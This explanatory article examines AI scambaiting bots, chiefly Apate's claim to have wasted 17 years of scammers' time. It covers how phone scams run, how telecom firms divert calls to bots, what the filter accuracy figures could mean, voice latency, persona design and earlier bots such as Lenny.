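# AI bots that waste scammers' time, and the claim of 17 years

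## The October 2026 report and the idea behind it

Scambaiting means pretending to fall for a scam to waste the scammer's time or to learn about the scam. People have done it as a hobby for years, by email and telephone. A scambaiting bot does this automatically, in speech or writing. It plays a persona, an invented person with an age, an accent, a temperament and a life story. Banks and telecom firms now pay for such bots. One seller is Apate, an Australian start-up that grew out of research at Macquarie University in Sydney.

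In October 2026 Apate said that its bots had held 2.5 million conversations with suspected scammers and used up 17 years of the scammers' time, which comes to about three and a half minutes a conversation. The company gave these figures to TechCrunch, a US technology news site, around the time of TechCrunch's Disrupt conference in San Francisco. Apate was pitching to investors there in the conference's start-up competition, according to Сизов (2026), in *Апате відправляє агентів ШІ під прикриттям, щоб їх шахраї могли обдурити*, a Ukrainian translation of the TechCrunch article. On 15 October Lacsina repeated both numbers in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, and other outlets did the same within days.

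All of this coverage traces back to the company itself. A Chinese report, 紫牛新闻's *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (2026), cautions that no independent party appears to have fully audited the figures. The articles also give different numbers of bots, from "thousands" (Сизов) to more than 350,000 (紫牛新闻). The difference may only reflect what counts as a separate bot, since one program can play many personas.

Such bots are meant to reduce losses to scams. Americans reported a record US$15.9 billion in scam losses to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for 2025, up 25% from the year before, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), which carries an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary programme Frontline. Most victims are too embarrassed to report, and the commission estimates that the real losses in 2024 were close to US$200 billion, some fifteen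 times what people reported that year. These totals cover scams of every kind, not just those carried out by telephone, and include romance and investment schemes that run entirely online.

### How a phone scam runs

Victims rarely record the calls in which they lose money, so researchers have turned to recordings that scambaiters publish. For *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues (2023) collected 341 calls from YouTube, about 90 hours of audio, and cut out the hosts' asides and the moment when the baiter stops pretending. Nearly all the calls belonged to a few types. In one, the caller poses as an officer of the US Social Security Administration and claims that the victim's number has turned up in a drug or money-laundering case. In others, the caller offers a refund, a reward or help with an infected computer.

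The researchers first sorted the scammers' remarks into 50 topics. They then used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method, to infer the unseen stages of each call from the sequence of topics. The stages came in a consistent order within each type of scam, which suggests that the callers were following scripts. As a check, three of the researchers labelled one call of each type by hand, and their labels agreed moderately to substantially with the model's. The evidence is better for the start of a call than for its end, because many recordings stop before the later stages and scammers improvise more as a call goes on.

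*Tricks used by phone scammers exposed in new study* (Molloy, 2022), an earlier account of the same research, reduces the scripts to four stages. Before the first stage, the victim gets a cold call or a recorded message, or sees a false virus warning on a web page with a number to ring. The scammer then gives a name and an official-sounding role and describes a serious problem in a matter-of-fact tone. Next, the scammer turns helpful and guides the victim step by step to a website, an online form or a program such as TeamViewer, which lets an outsider control the victim's computer. If the victim hesitates, the scammer threatens arrest or a court case and presses the victim to settle the matter before the call ends. The last stage is payment by card, bank transfer or gift card.

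Wood and colleagues noticed several smaller habits. Scammers ask for exact sums, never round ones. They sometimes hand the victim to someone else, often a "supervisor", after a milestone such as installing the remote-control program. They tend to make friendly small talk close to the payment instructions, where trust matters most. If a call drags on, the scammer may hang up and call again later, so a single scam can stretch over days. *Beyond the Prank* (Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a refund scam, the scammer also uses the remote access to fake evidence that the victim has received too much money, then demands the difference back.

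Alsyefi and colleagues report that conversations in technical support scams last about 17 minutes on average. In the YouTube collection, calls of each main type average between 14 and 18 minutes, but the baiters were prolonging them on purpose and the researchers had selected long, coherent ones. At 17 minutes a call, a scammer could fit at most 28 calls into an eight-hour shift.

Scammers can reach people for almost nothing. Internet telephony makes calls cheap and hides where they come from, and scammers can use a recorded message to screen people first. *Scamming the scammers* (Molloy, 2023) cites Dali Kaafar, the Macquarie professor who founded Apate, as saying that scammers make thousands of calls a week, succeed with a small percentage of them and live off the large sums those few victims lose. This explains why a scammer's working hours are scarce. Someone who hangs up at once takes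 up a few seconds of a scammer's time, while someone who sounds worried, follows instructions and never pays may take up half an hour.

The scammers' own conduct supports this account. Scambaiters told Alsyefi and colleagues that some call centres ask for a code displayed on the false virus warning, to check that the caller has really seen it. They wouldn't bother to screen callers if talking to the wrong ones did them no harm. But an hour with a false victim protects someone only if the scammer would otherwise have spent it on a real one. If a call centre has more staff than promising victims, some of that time would have been idle anyway.

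### The hobbyists

Human scambaiters worked on this principle long before software did. Some humiliated scammers; Сизов mentions baiters who got them to read entire books aloud or get absurd tattoos. Alsyefi and colleagues interviewed 17 scambaiters who specialized in technical support scams. These baiters took the work more seriously, though many also enjoyed it. Some had started out of anger at repeated scam calls, and most had watched well-known YouTube baiters such as Jim Browning, Kitboga and Scammer Payback. About half had no formal technical training. One kept a cheat sheet for each persona with a false birthday, address and card numbers, and almost all let scammers connect only to an isolated machine, usually a simulated computer running inside the real one. Besides wasting scammers' time, most wanted to collect details such as bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, which they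 passed to banks, phone carriers or the police. One counted a call as a full success only if it produced an account number, the bank's name, and the beneficiary's name and address. The researchers recruited mainly through dedicated forums and screened out most applicants, so people who bait scammers purely for fun are probably under-represented.

### From one call to a company

The hobby takes as much of the baiter's time as the scammer's. Kaafar ran into this problem when a scammer called during a family picnic. The caller claimed to be from a well-known technology company, according to 张 in *“假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”*, a Chinese article on Apate's business, and Kaafar played along to amuse the children. Lacsina writes that the call lasted 44 minutes, while the university's magazine reported in 2023 that it lasted 40 minutes, over lunch. Kaafar realized that the scammer could not have been cheating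 anyone else in that time, but Molloy quotes him as saying it was also "40 minutes of my own life I wouldn't get back". The solution was to have a bot play the victim.

The work at Macquarie began with the scammers' scripts, and Wood and colleagues say their original motive was to build "victim bots". By June 2023 the team had a prototype that spoke in cloned voices. They had trained it on scam calls, scam emails and chat logs, and were testing it on real scammers, whom they attracted by posting phone numbers around the internet. Its calls averaged five minutes, against a target of 40. Australia's Office of National Intelligence partly funded the project through a research grant programme.

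Later work used large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can write a bot's replies. In *Bot Wars Evolved*, Basta, Atkins and Kaafar (2025) had these models play both scammer and victim, and compared 3,200 of the resulting dialogues with what they describe as 179 hours of human scambaiting. The true amount may be about half that, because a table in the 2023 paper gives the same total, but the durations listed above it add up to only 90 hours.

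Kaafar founded Apate with Peter Eckermann and Brad Joffe in 2024 as a spin-out from the university, and named it after the Greek goddess of deception. He is the company's chief executive and remains a professor at Macquarie and head of its Cyber Security Hub, as the podcast Don't Stop Us Now notes. He is also an author of both the 2023 and the 2025 papers, so much of the published research behind Apate's bots comes from people with a connection to the product.

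The company has raised money twice, and press reports give the two sums in different currencies.

| Round | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A$2.5 million (about US$1.6 million) | OIF Ventures led the round; Investible took part |
| August 2026 | US$8.15 million | Brought total funding to nearly US$10 million |

Startup Daily's *AI-powered cyber-intelligence startup Apate.AI nabs $2.5 million Seed round* (2025) gives the Australian-dollar figure for 2025, and *Apate.AI* (2025), an entry in VCBacked's database of start-up investments, gives the US equivalent. EconoTimes' *Apate Completes $8.15 Million Seed Round for Scam-Engagement AI* (2026) gives the second round and the total, which fits the sum of the two rounds in US dollars. 紫牛新闻 reports that Apate has since re-registered in Delaware and plans a London office. Its best-known customers are still two Australian companies,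 Commonwealth Bank and the telecom firm TPG. Apate says TPG has diverted nearly 590,000 suspicious calls to the bots.

### Two aims, and the one that customers pay for

Kaafar said in a radio interview, Marketplace's *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers* (2025), that the bots are meant to keep scammers talking and away from real customers, and to extract scam intelligence from them. Scam intelligence means details that identify a scam operation, such as its bank accounts, crypto wallets, phone numbers and websites. The hobbyists had the same two goals.

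The emphasis has shifted from wasting scammers' time to gathering intelligence. In 2023 Kaafar called keeping scammers on the line the bots' "primary objective" and said they also contributed to intelligence. *Apate.AI*, an undated page on Macquarie University's site for start-ups, also focuses on wasted time and expresses the hope that scam calls might be "all but eradicated". By October 2026 intelligence had become the priority. Apate's customers are banks, telecom firms, government agencies and utilities, and Сизов describes the information as more important to them than the scammers' lost time.

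The reason is largely timing. A bank usually learns which account a scammer uses after a customer has sent money there, when it can do little except try to recover the money. A scammer who believes that a bot is about to pay has to tell it where to send the money, and 张 points out that this gives the bank a chance to check the account and step in before a real customer pays. Banks also have a growing financial interest in preventing these losses, because British rules have required them to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a transfer since October 2024.

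Wasted time is harder to sell than account numbers. When a bot ties up a scammer for half an hour, it helps whoever the scammer would have reached next, who may use a different bank. An account number is something a particular bank can act on. Wasting time and collecting account numbers are compatible up to a point, since payment details tend to come late in the script and a bot has to last long enough to get them. After that, extra minutes add to the total of wasted time but may give the bank no new information. A short conversation that yields an account can be worth more to a paying customer than a long one that yields none, but the 17-year figure measures only time.

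## Getting scammers to reach a bot instead of a person

A bot can get an account number only from a scammer who contacts it. According to 张, Apate arranges this contact in two ways. In call diversion, a telecom firm sends a suspected scam call to a bot instead of to the customer being called. Apate also sets up decoy numbers, which are phone numbers or accounts with no real user, and lets scammers find them. Diversion gives the bots a large supply of calls, but the telecom firm has to guess which callers are scammers before they speak. Decoys require less guessing because hardly anyone has an honest reason to contact them.

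### Call diversion

When a call enters a telecom firm's network, often from another carrier, it carries a number that is supposed to identify the caller. The firm checks this number first. According to 1Stream's *telstra spam protect*, a notice about call blocking in Australia, the wholesale carrier Symbio blocks a call if the number is invalid, known from a confirmed scam, or on the do-not-originate list. This list contains numbers that should never make outgoing calls, such as those of helplines that only receive them. 1Stream also reports that by March 2025 TPG was blocking calls from numbers on the list and from numbers in confirmed scams.

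Scammers get round such checks by spoofing, which means making their calls show someone else's number. Blocking that number may also block calls from its real owner, as 1Stream acknowledges, so firms also look at how a number is used. The Australian industry code's warning signs include unusually heavy traffic and customer complaints about callers who seem to be fishing for information, according to Information Age's *Vodafone traces millions of scam calls to one telco* (2026).

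Software can weigh many such signals together. In 2024, before it used any bots, TPG was running a filter called CallShield. According to EFTM's *TPG Telecom launches AI powered CallShield to protect customers from scams* (2024), CallShield applies machine learning to subscribers' behaviour in real time. Its maker, Mavenir (2024), said that the number of fraudulent calls TPG blocked had risen by 280%. Such filters typically score each call, and the firm chooses the score above which it will act.

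The firm can then connect a call, block it or divert it. Since March 2025, blocked callers on TPG's network have heard a recording that begins "This call did not reach your intended destination". A scammer who hears this learns that the number no longer works and can switch to another. If the call goes to a bot instead, the scammer hears somebody answer and has no reason to switch.

GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade association, describes what happens next at TPG. A bot takes the call, and software analyses the conversation to identify the organization the scammer is impersonating, the script, and any bank account or crypto wallet mentioned. TPG uses the results to refine its detection rules. If the caller turns out to be innocent, a "false positive escape" restores the call in under 20 seconds. GSMA does not explain how this works, but the bot's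 conversation presumably serves as a second test after the filter. Kaafar says in CIO&Leader's *Outsmarting the scammers* that Apate can distinguish genuine callers from scammers and pass this information back to the industry.

The bots receive only calls that the filter flags as suspicious. A scam call that gets past the filter goes to a customer and leaves no transcript, so TPG can use the bots' conversations to correct false alarms much more easily than to find the scams the filter misses.

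Diversion also gives the person the scammer called little protection beyond what blocking already provides. Niesche (2025) writes in *Artificial intelligence a smart weapon to scam the scammers*, an article in The Australian, that TPG routinely blocks scam calls and has sent some of them to the bots instead since April 2025. Symbio has joined a similar trial, which sends AI bots some of the calls it would have blocked. The customer's phone would not have rung in either case, so the extra benefit of diversion has to come from the scammer's lost time and from the information, and it goes to other people.

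### Decoys

To set up a decoy, the operator needs a phone number that nobody uses and a way for scammers to come across it. The Macquarie team advertised its numbers online in 2023, but decoys can also be left unadvertised inside a phone network, where scammers who dial at random or work through a range of numbers will sometimes reach one. When a scammer calls or texts, a bot replies.

Commonwealth Bank uses dedicated numbers, arranged by Apate and separate from its customer lines, according to Reverseau's *AI Chatbots Fight Scammers*, an unsigned blog post and so a weak source. This makes sense because a bank doesn't carry its customers' phone calls and so can't divert them itself. Yet in June 2025 the bank reported "hundreds of thousands of scam calls diverted to bots" in its pilot (CommBank, 2025). TPG or another telecom firm may have diverted some of these calls, so adding the bank's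 total to TPG's could count some calls twice.

Many scams involve no incoming call for a filter to catch, because the victim rings a number on a fake virus warning or the whole fraud takes place in a chat group. Сизов writes that Apate's bots therefore also answer suspicious texts and emails, click on phishing links (links to fake websites that steal passwords or card details) and join social media groups. 紫牛新闻 adds that text bots patrol forums and group chats and approach suspected scammers, posing as possible victims. According to the same article, bots that placed calls for an unnamed Australian bank disrupted 22 scam operations.

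Some decoys identify scammers more reliably than others. Someone who rings an unused number is probably a scammer, but could be a telemarketer, a person who misdialled or a friend of the number's previous owner. With a text or an email, software can read the message before the bot replies, whereas a call filter has to decide before anyone speaks. Scammers are harder to identify in an investment group, which may also contain real victims, some of whom recommend the scheme in good faith. If the bot contacts someone first, it may pick the wrong person.

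Diversion can supply many more calls than a decoy, because scammers already call the customers of any large telecom firm in great numbers. A decoy gets only the calls and messages that happen to reach it. But its operator doesn't need access to a telecom firm's call traffic, and the decoy can receive scams that a telecom firm's filter would have missed. A telecom firm that ran both could check its filter by counting how many of the scam calls that reached its decoys had passed through the filter unflagged.

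### How many calls TPG has diverted

TPG Telecom, which runs the Vodafone brand in Australia, is the best-documented user of call diversion. GSMA reports that it diverted more than 280,000 scam calls in its pilot but does not give the dates. Reverseau gives the same number for a four-month trial that began in April 2025, and Niesche confirms the starting month. By December 2025 the total had passed 435,000, according to Niesche's article, which is based on an interview with Amelia Limbrick, who manages fraud and scam prevention at Vodafone. The latest figure, from October 2026, is nearly 590,000, but EconoTimes does not say what period it covers.

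| Calls diverted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 280,000 | About four months from April 2025 | GSMA; dates from Reverseau |
| More than 435,000 | April to mid-December 2025 | Niesche |
| Nearly 590,000 | Not stated; published 16 October 2026 | EconoTimes |

The three numbers appear to come from a single running total. If so, TPG sent the bots about 2,300 calls a day during the pilot, about 1,100 a day from then until mid-December, and about 500 a day after that. These rates are rough because they are based on publication dates, and the last total may have been months old when it was published. The slowdown may also have occurred because scammers changed their methods or TPG became more selective about which calls it diverts.

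Another of Apate's statements is hard to reconcile with these totals. In *Groundbreaking research tackling real-world problem*, an undated profile from the Australian Department of Education, Kaafar says one telecom firm was using Apate's technology to block almost 10,000 scam calls a day. At that rate, TPG would have passed 280,000 in a month. Kaafar doesn't name the firm, so it may be a different customer, or the figure may come from a busy period at TPG.

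TPG's calls make up less than a quarter of Apate's 2.5 million conversations, even if every diverted call is counted as a conversation. The rest must have come from other customers, decoys and written channels, but Apate's published total does not separate them. This matters because the certainty that a scammer was at the other end differs between a call picked out by a filter, a call to a decoy and an exchange of text messages.

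Diverted calls are also a tiny part of the scam traffic. Limbrick told Niesche that Vodafone had blocked 37 million fraudulent calls outright in 2025, about 85 for every one that went to a bot. Australian telecom firms blocked 109.9 million scam calls between October and December 2025, according to *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2026), a quarterly report by ACMA, the country's communications regulator. That is about 1.2 million a day, so the 590,000 calls TPG has sent to bots since April 2025 equal about half a day of blocking nationwide.

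### What "98% accuracy" could mean

GSMA also credits the TPG pilot with "98% scam traffic detection accuracy" but does not define the term. It could mean that the filter classified 98% of all calls correctly, that it caught 98% of the scam calls, or that 98% of the calls it diverted were scams. These are very different achievements because most phone calls are not scams.

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 calls and 2% of them, or 20,000, are scams. A filter that is right 98% of the time about both kinds of call will flag 19,600 of the scams and miss 400. It will also wrongly flag 2% of the 980,000 innocent calls, which is another 19,600. Half of the calls it flags are therefore false positives, innocent calls treated as scams, even though it classifies 98% of all calls correctly. A filter that never flagged anything would have the same overall accuracy, since 98% of the calls are innocent.

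Three quantities determine the result. If *p* is the share of all calls that are scams, *s* the share of scams that the filter flags and *f* the share of innocent calls that it flags by mistake, then the proportion of flagged calls that really are scams is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When scams are rare, *f* matters most because it applies to so many calls. The firm can reduce it by requiring a higher score before it acts, but this lets more scams through. The table shows how this might work for the same million calls. The error rates are also invented.

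| Setting of the filter | Scams flagged | Scams missed | Innocent calls flagged | Innocent share of flagged calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 98% of scams and 2% of innocent calls | 19,600 | 400 | 19,600 | 50% |
| Flags 80% of scams and 0.1% of innocent calls | 16,000 | 4,000 | 980 | About 6% |
| Flags 50% of scams and 0.01% of innocent calls | 10,000 | 10,000 | 98 | About 1% |

A telecom firm has a reason to flag more calls, because the Australian regulator has penalized carriers for failing to block scam calls, according to Information Age. But it also has a reason to flag fewer, because customers will complain if their doctor can't reach them. Diverting calls to a bot may ease the problem a little. A blocked innocent caller doesn't get through at all, while one who reaches a bot should lose no more than 20 seconds if the escape works every time.

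TPG's real results are probably much better than those in the first row of the table, because it appears to divert calls that it already had grounds to block, and a larger share of those would be scams. If 500,000 of a million calls were scams, the same filter would flag 490,000 scams and 10,000 innocent calls, so only 2% of the flagged calls would be innocent.

GSMA's figure could mean several things, and the easiest to measure would have been the share of diverted calls that were scams. Apate could have checked its conversations from the diverted calls, but neither it nor TPG could readily count the scams that the filter missed. If the figure does mean that share, about 5,600 of the 280,000 diverted calls were not scams, or some 46 a day. GSMA does not give the number of calls that went through the false positive escape, which would help to settle what the figure means. Even checking the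 conversations would have been difficult, because the diverted calls lasted only about half a minute on average and many must have ended before the caller said anything revealing.

GSMA isn't an independent source either. Apate is one of its members, and one sentence in the case study describes what "we" began doing for customers, which suggests that one of the companies involved supplied the text.

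A second figure of 98%, unrelated to the filter's accuracy, has since appeared in the news. Vodafone analysed 25 million scam calls to its customers between July 2025 and July 2026 and found that 98.35% had come through the network of Symbio, the carrier that joined the bot trial. Symbio's parent company, Aussie Broadband, replied that Symbio sells numbers on to other firms and can't control what their customers do with them, but disconnects persistent offenders. If Vodafone is right, a call's route is a useful signal. Vodafone still couldn't divert every call from Symbio, which serves more than 500 corporate clients, because the 98.35% figure doesn't measure how many of Symbio's calls are scams.

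### Offering diversion to other telecom firms

Apate hopes to reach many more networks through Mobileum, a Silicon Valley company that sells fraud detection and other analytics to telecom firms and has more than 1,000 customers. The two companies announced a partnership in September 2026 in Mobileum's *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026). Mobileum will connect its data platform to Apate's bots, so that a suspicious call on a client's network goes to a bot and whatever the scammer reveals goes back into Mobileum's security products. This should be simpler for Mobileum's existing clients than building their own link to Apate, although GSMA describes TPG's direct connection as low-cost.

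The press release names no telecom firm that has signed up, and Telecompaper's *Mobileum and Apate.ai partner on conversational AI agents* describes the collaboration as yet to start. The press release does mention "tens of thousands of interactions per day". At 20,000 a day, the bots would reach Apate's total of 2.5 million conversations in about four months, so either most of those conversations are recent or an "interaction" is smaller than a conversation, such as a single text message.

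A new client couldn't assume it would match TPG's 98%, whatever that figure measures. Each network gets a different mix of scam and innocent calls, and a filter that works well in Australia may do worse where scammers use different numbers and behave differently. The client would have to set its own threshold, then check a sample of the diverted calls to see how many came from innocent people.

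## Sounding like a person and keeping the scammer talking

A bot has to reply quickly and sensibly enough for the scammer to carry on with the script. Usually, speech recognition turns the scammer's words into text, a large language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis turns the reply into audio.

Apate runs its bots on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing platform. It gets its language models through AWS's Bedrock service, which offers models from several companies, and runs its speech models on AWS's SageMaker service. Audio streams to and from the speech models at the same time, so the software can start transcribing a sentence before the scammer has finished it.

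### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a scammer posing as a bank employee says that someone has just charged $912.40 to the victim's card, and asks for the card number to cancel the payment. The recognition software transcribes this as the scammer talks. After a short silence, it treats the scammer's turn as over and sends the text to the language model, along with the earlier conversation and instructions. These describe the persona and set a goal, such as sounding worried and cooperative without giving the number yet. The model might reply that the card is in the kitchen and ask the scammer to hold on. The synthesis software can speak the first words while the model is still writing the rest.

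Each step adds a delay, and suppliers publish figures for some of them. BriefGlance's *Deepgram's AWS Integration Unlocks Real-Time Voice AI for Enterprises* (2025) reports a delay of less than 300 milliseconds for a speech recognition model that AWS customers can run on SageMaker. CallSphere, which sells voice agents, estimates that using a language model in a different Amazon region adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, and that Amazon's most lifelike voices take about 150 milliseconds longer than its standard neural ones. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026), a Macquarie University study, estimates that each language model request takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, or 1.5 to 6 seconds for three in a row.

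The example below combines some of these figures with assumed values for the remaining steps.

| Step | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure the scammer has finished | 500 ms | Assumed |
| Speech recognition | 300 ms | Upper limit from BriefGlance |
| Language model's reply | 500 ms | Low end of the estimate in *Game of Phones* |
| Start of speech synthesis | 250 ms | Assumed |
| Playback over the phone network | 100 ms | Assumed |
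| Total | 1,650 ms | |

People in conversation usually answer within a fraction of a second, so a gap of 1.65 seconds is long, but it would not be strange from someone old or flustered. If the model takes two seconds, the gap grows to 3.15 seconds. The *Game of Phones* bot makes three requests per turn, so on the same assumptions it would take between 2.65 and 7.15 seconds. Basta and colleagues write that their delay is acceptable because scammers in baiting calls tolerate pauses of three to five seconds. But their own estimate goes up to six seconds, not counting recognition or synthesis, and they did not try the system on a live call.

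Some newer models take in speech and produce speech directly, without the chain. AWS reports an average delay of under a second for one customer using its speech-to-speech model, Nova Sonic. CallSphere found that OpenAI's real-time voice service began replying to short remarks 350 milliseconds sooner than a model on Bedrock. Slow, robotic assistants make customers hang up, according to HKU SPACE's *How Loka Built a Natural, Low-Latency Voice Agent*, but a scammer who expects money may be more patient. The chain also has an advantage for scambaiting because it produces text at each step, which other software can search for account numbers or use to choose the next tactic.

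### Pauses, interruptions and fillers

Wolf (2025), in *ConversationRelay Architecture for Voice AI Applications Built on AWS*, lists interruptions and delay among the difficulties of building a good phone agent. A bot has to judge from sound alone whether the scammer has finished speaking or has only paused to find the next line of the script. If it replies after too short a silence, it interrupts the scammer mid-sentence, but if it waits longer, every reply comes late.

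Scammers also interrupt on purpose. Wood and colleagues found that they talk over victims to put off questions, and that some angrily order victims not to interrupt. A bot therefore has to keep listening while it speaks and stop when the scammer cuts in, though preferably not for a cough or an "okay". It also needs to record how much of its reply it spoke before stopping, or the model may later refer to something the scammer never heard.

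Overlapping speech is hard to transcribe from a single recording. In the YouTube calls, the transcription software usually attributed it to only one speaker. A bot on a live call has an easier task because the scammer's voice can arrive on a separate channel from its own.

Fillers such as "um" or "let me see" can hide some of the delay. The bot plays a stored filler as soon as the scammer stops talking, which gives the model a second or two to write the real answer. A filler loses its value if it comes before every reply. Fillers also suit some personas. Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017), in *Using chatbots against voice spam*, studied Lenny, an early bot made of fixed recordings, and noticed that almost every line contained a false start, a repetition or an "uh". These stumbles helped callers hear Lenny as an old man, and they could then attribute his other oddities to his age.

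### What a persona is for

Apate's personas use Australian slang and humour, according to 张. One of them, Malcolm, is an elderly man with a British accent. In an exchange The Guardian reported in 2024, Malcolm asked a scammer what business the call was about, which invited the scammer to explain everything again. Kaafar told Marketplace that the company tries to create "a perfect victim".

A good persona makes the bot's weaknesses seem natural. A character who is hard of hearing can ask the scammer to repeat a sentence when speech recognition fails, and one who is unused to computers can take a long time to follow a simple instruction. The persona's details have to fit together. Sahin and colleagues advise designers to make the voice, accent, sex and apparent age consistent from the first words, and to let other facts, such as a daughter or a job as a musician, come out later.

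The Macquarie researchers write such personas in two layers. In *Bot Wars Evolved*, the first layer gave the language model only broad limits, such as an age range, and the model invented the rest. The second layer listed tactics for prolonging the conversation. Because the model fills in the details, it can produce many victims from one set of instructions. For instance, seven age groups, two sexes, 20 accents, 25 temperaments and 50 life stories give 350,000 combinations, the number of bots in one press report about Apate. That number is therefore weak evidence of how many of the characters are convincing or how many calls the company can handle at once.

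A bot also has to remember the details it invents. *Bot Wars Evolved* gave its models only the last 20 remarks, ten from each side. In a conversation of 35 turns, a date of birth from the opening minutes would have been lost well before the end, and the model might then have invented another. Some human baiters avoid this by keeping a written cheat sheet. A bot's software can do the same by storing each invented fact and adding the list to every request to the model.

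Making the persona seem wealthy may also help. Scammers in the calls that Wood and colleagues collected often asked for approximate bank balances. The researchers believe this helps scammers estimate a victim's value, because the most promising victims get more time and often go to more senior scammers. A persona with large savings should therefore last longer and occupy someone whose time is worth more, although an experienced scammer may be harder to fool.

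### Why stalling leaves the scammer hopeful

A scammer who wants to earn as much as possible should stay on the line only while the present victim looks more profitable than the next call. Let *p* be the chance, in the scammer's mind, that this victim will pay, *G* the expected sum, *T* the minutes still needed to get it, and *c* the average earnings per minute from fresh calls. The scammer should carry on as long as

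*pG* / *T* > *c*

Suppose new calls bring in $1 a minute. A victim with a 10% chance of paying $500 within 20 minutes is worth $2.50 a minute, so the scammer stays. If the chance falls to 3%, that drops to 75 cents a minute and the scammer should hang up. Time already spent doesn't affect the calculation, though it may make a real scammer reluctant to hang up. A good stalling tactic uses up minutes while the chance of payment, *p*, stays high and the time left until payment, *T*, seems short.

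Pretending to mishear is an easy way to keep the scammer talking. A victim who didn't catch the instruction hasn't refused it, and the scammer expects one more repetition to solve the problem. Asking questions also helps, because people who intend to hang up rarely ask how a refund works. Asking for repeats too often makes *T* look longer, so Sahin and colleagues recommend varying the reason, such as a bad line, a noise in the house or somebody else in the room.

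Complying until the last step is a stronger tactic. The supposed victim opens the website, reads out the page and fills in the form, but gets the final digit wrong. Each completed step suggests to the scammer that payment is near. Scammers also rely on small commitments. Wood and colleagues describe how scammers get victims to agree that they want the problem fixed, then set them a series of tasks. A bot that goes along with these tasks may make the scammer feel committed instead.

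Pretending to fetch a card gives the scammer the most hope, because the victim seems to have agreed to pay. It also lets the bot stay silent for a minute or more. If the bot then reads out an invented card number, the scammer may try it, find that it fails and ask for another card.

How fast the bot speaks may also matter. Wood and colleagues noticed that baiters who spoke more slowly tended to be talking to scammers who spoke more slowly. This is only a correlation, but if the baiter's pace influences the scammer's, a slow persona would make both sides of the conversation take longer.

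*Game of Phones* includes an annotated example of these tactics in a simulated call between two language models. The scammer is friendly at first, and the bot asks which account the call concerns. When the scammer becomes urgent, the bot says it is driving and asks to pull over. By turn 20 it has given an invented card number and expiry date, and it asks why the scammer also needs the security code. At turn 23, when the scammer presses again, it says its phone is down to 1% battery. One turn later, sounding unsure, it offers three digits.

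The researchers count this as a win for the scammer because the card details are complete and the simulation ends. On a real call, the invented card wouldn't work, and arguing about why it had failed could take up more time.

### Lenny and other bots with fixed lines

Some of the best evidence about real callers comes from Lenny, which is much simpler than any of today's bots. Lenny recognizes no words and plays 16 recordings in a fixed order. It plays the next recording once the caller has stopped talking for 1.55 seconds, and says "Hello?" if the caller doesn't respond within seven seconds. After the sixteenth recording, it goes back to the fifth and keeps looping from there for as long as the caller stays.

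One call shows how Lenny's recordings can pass for conversation. Lenny answers and gives his name, and the caller, Michelle, greets him, names her company and asks how he is. In the second recording, Lenny says he can't hear well, so she repeats part of her introduction and asks whether he can hear her now. The third recording is a "yes". Michelle briefly mentions why she is calling, and the fourth recording, a more enthusiastic "yes", sounds like permission to continue. The recordings fit even though none is a response to what she has said, because callers who follow a script tend to want to be heard, get agreement and go on, in that order.

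Sahin and colleagues had 200 calls transcribed from a public collection of 487 Lenny calls on YouTube. The average call lasted 10 minutes and 13 seconds and had about 58 conversational turns. Lenny began to repeat himself in 72% of the calls. In only 11 calls, or about 5%, the caller said that Lenny was a recording or an automated system. Seven callers thought that Lenny had dementia or tried to reach his nurse, and four asked whether he was playing a prank. Kaspersky notes that one caller talked for more than 40 minutes before suspecting a recording.

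These figures exaggerate Lenny's typical performance because the server's owner chose which calls to publish. The server's full log covers 19,402 calls over 18 months, and 78% of them lasted less than two minutes, some because of faulty call forwarding and many because an automatic dialler had nobody free to talk. The 4,094 longer calls averaged 5.6 minutes, so the average for all calls must lie between about 1.2 and 2.8 minutes. Vice's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet's Favorite Telemarketing Troll* quotes a source called Mango, who says that only 1 to 2% of calls last longer than ten minutes.

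Most of the 200 callers were telemarketers or fundraisers. Only 59 were scammers, and they stayed on the line for significantly less time than the others. They hung up without saying goodbye in 89% of the scam calls and swore in 10%. Callers running technical support scams were the least patient, probably because Lenny never followed an instruction. The 5% figure counts only people who said aloud that they had noticed, so it may miss scammers who noticed and hung up without comment. Two of the callers who noticed said they were still getting paid for the call, so their employers bore some of the cost of the lost time.

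Other early systems also used prepared replies, but varied them. Jolly Roger, a paid service with several personas, answered telemarketers with random recorded remarks. Re:scam worked by email and chose its replies at random from a set of templates. In 2024, the British mobile operator O2 instead used a language model to write the replies for Daisy, a bot that played a chatty grandmother.

### Tests by email

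Researchers could test written replies on real scammers before spoken ones were practical, because an email bot has hours to answer and needs no voice. In *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, Chen, Wang and Edwards (2022) collected 877 scam emails from public databases and answered them automatically over about a month. They divided the scammers equally among three kinds of reply. One program identified the type of scam and sent a prepared answer. Another generated its text with GPT-Neo, an early open language model, further trained on emails by human scambaiters. The third used the same model with additional training on business emails from Enron.

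They received answers from 130 scammers, or 15%. Many of the answers were automatic, and the researchers excluded any conversation in which the same message came back more than twice. The remaining conversations divide as follows.

| Replies written by | Conversations | Scammers' replies | Average per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 20 | 49 | 2.45 |
| GPT-Neo, trained on baiters' emails | 16 | 33 | 2.06 |
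| GPT-Neo, trained on baiters' and business emails | 17 | 68 | 4.00 |

The templates drew in the most scammers, but they could not answer specific questions, and scammers lost interest after a few rounds. The model with broader training held the longest conversations, but its advantage comes from two that lasted 23 and 15 rounds. If each round means one reply from the scammer, the model's other 15 conversations averaged two replies, no better than the alternatives.

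The 23-round conversation began with an imaginary fortune in a bank account. The scammer grew suspicious when the bot gave no personal details. The bot responded with an emotional plea for better treatment and mentioned that it was travelling to London. The scammer then asked for a copy of the plane ticket. The bot went on about its visa and journey until it wrote a meaningless sentence, and the scammer stopped writing.

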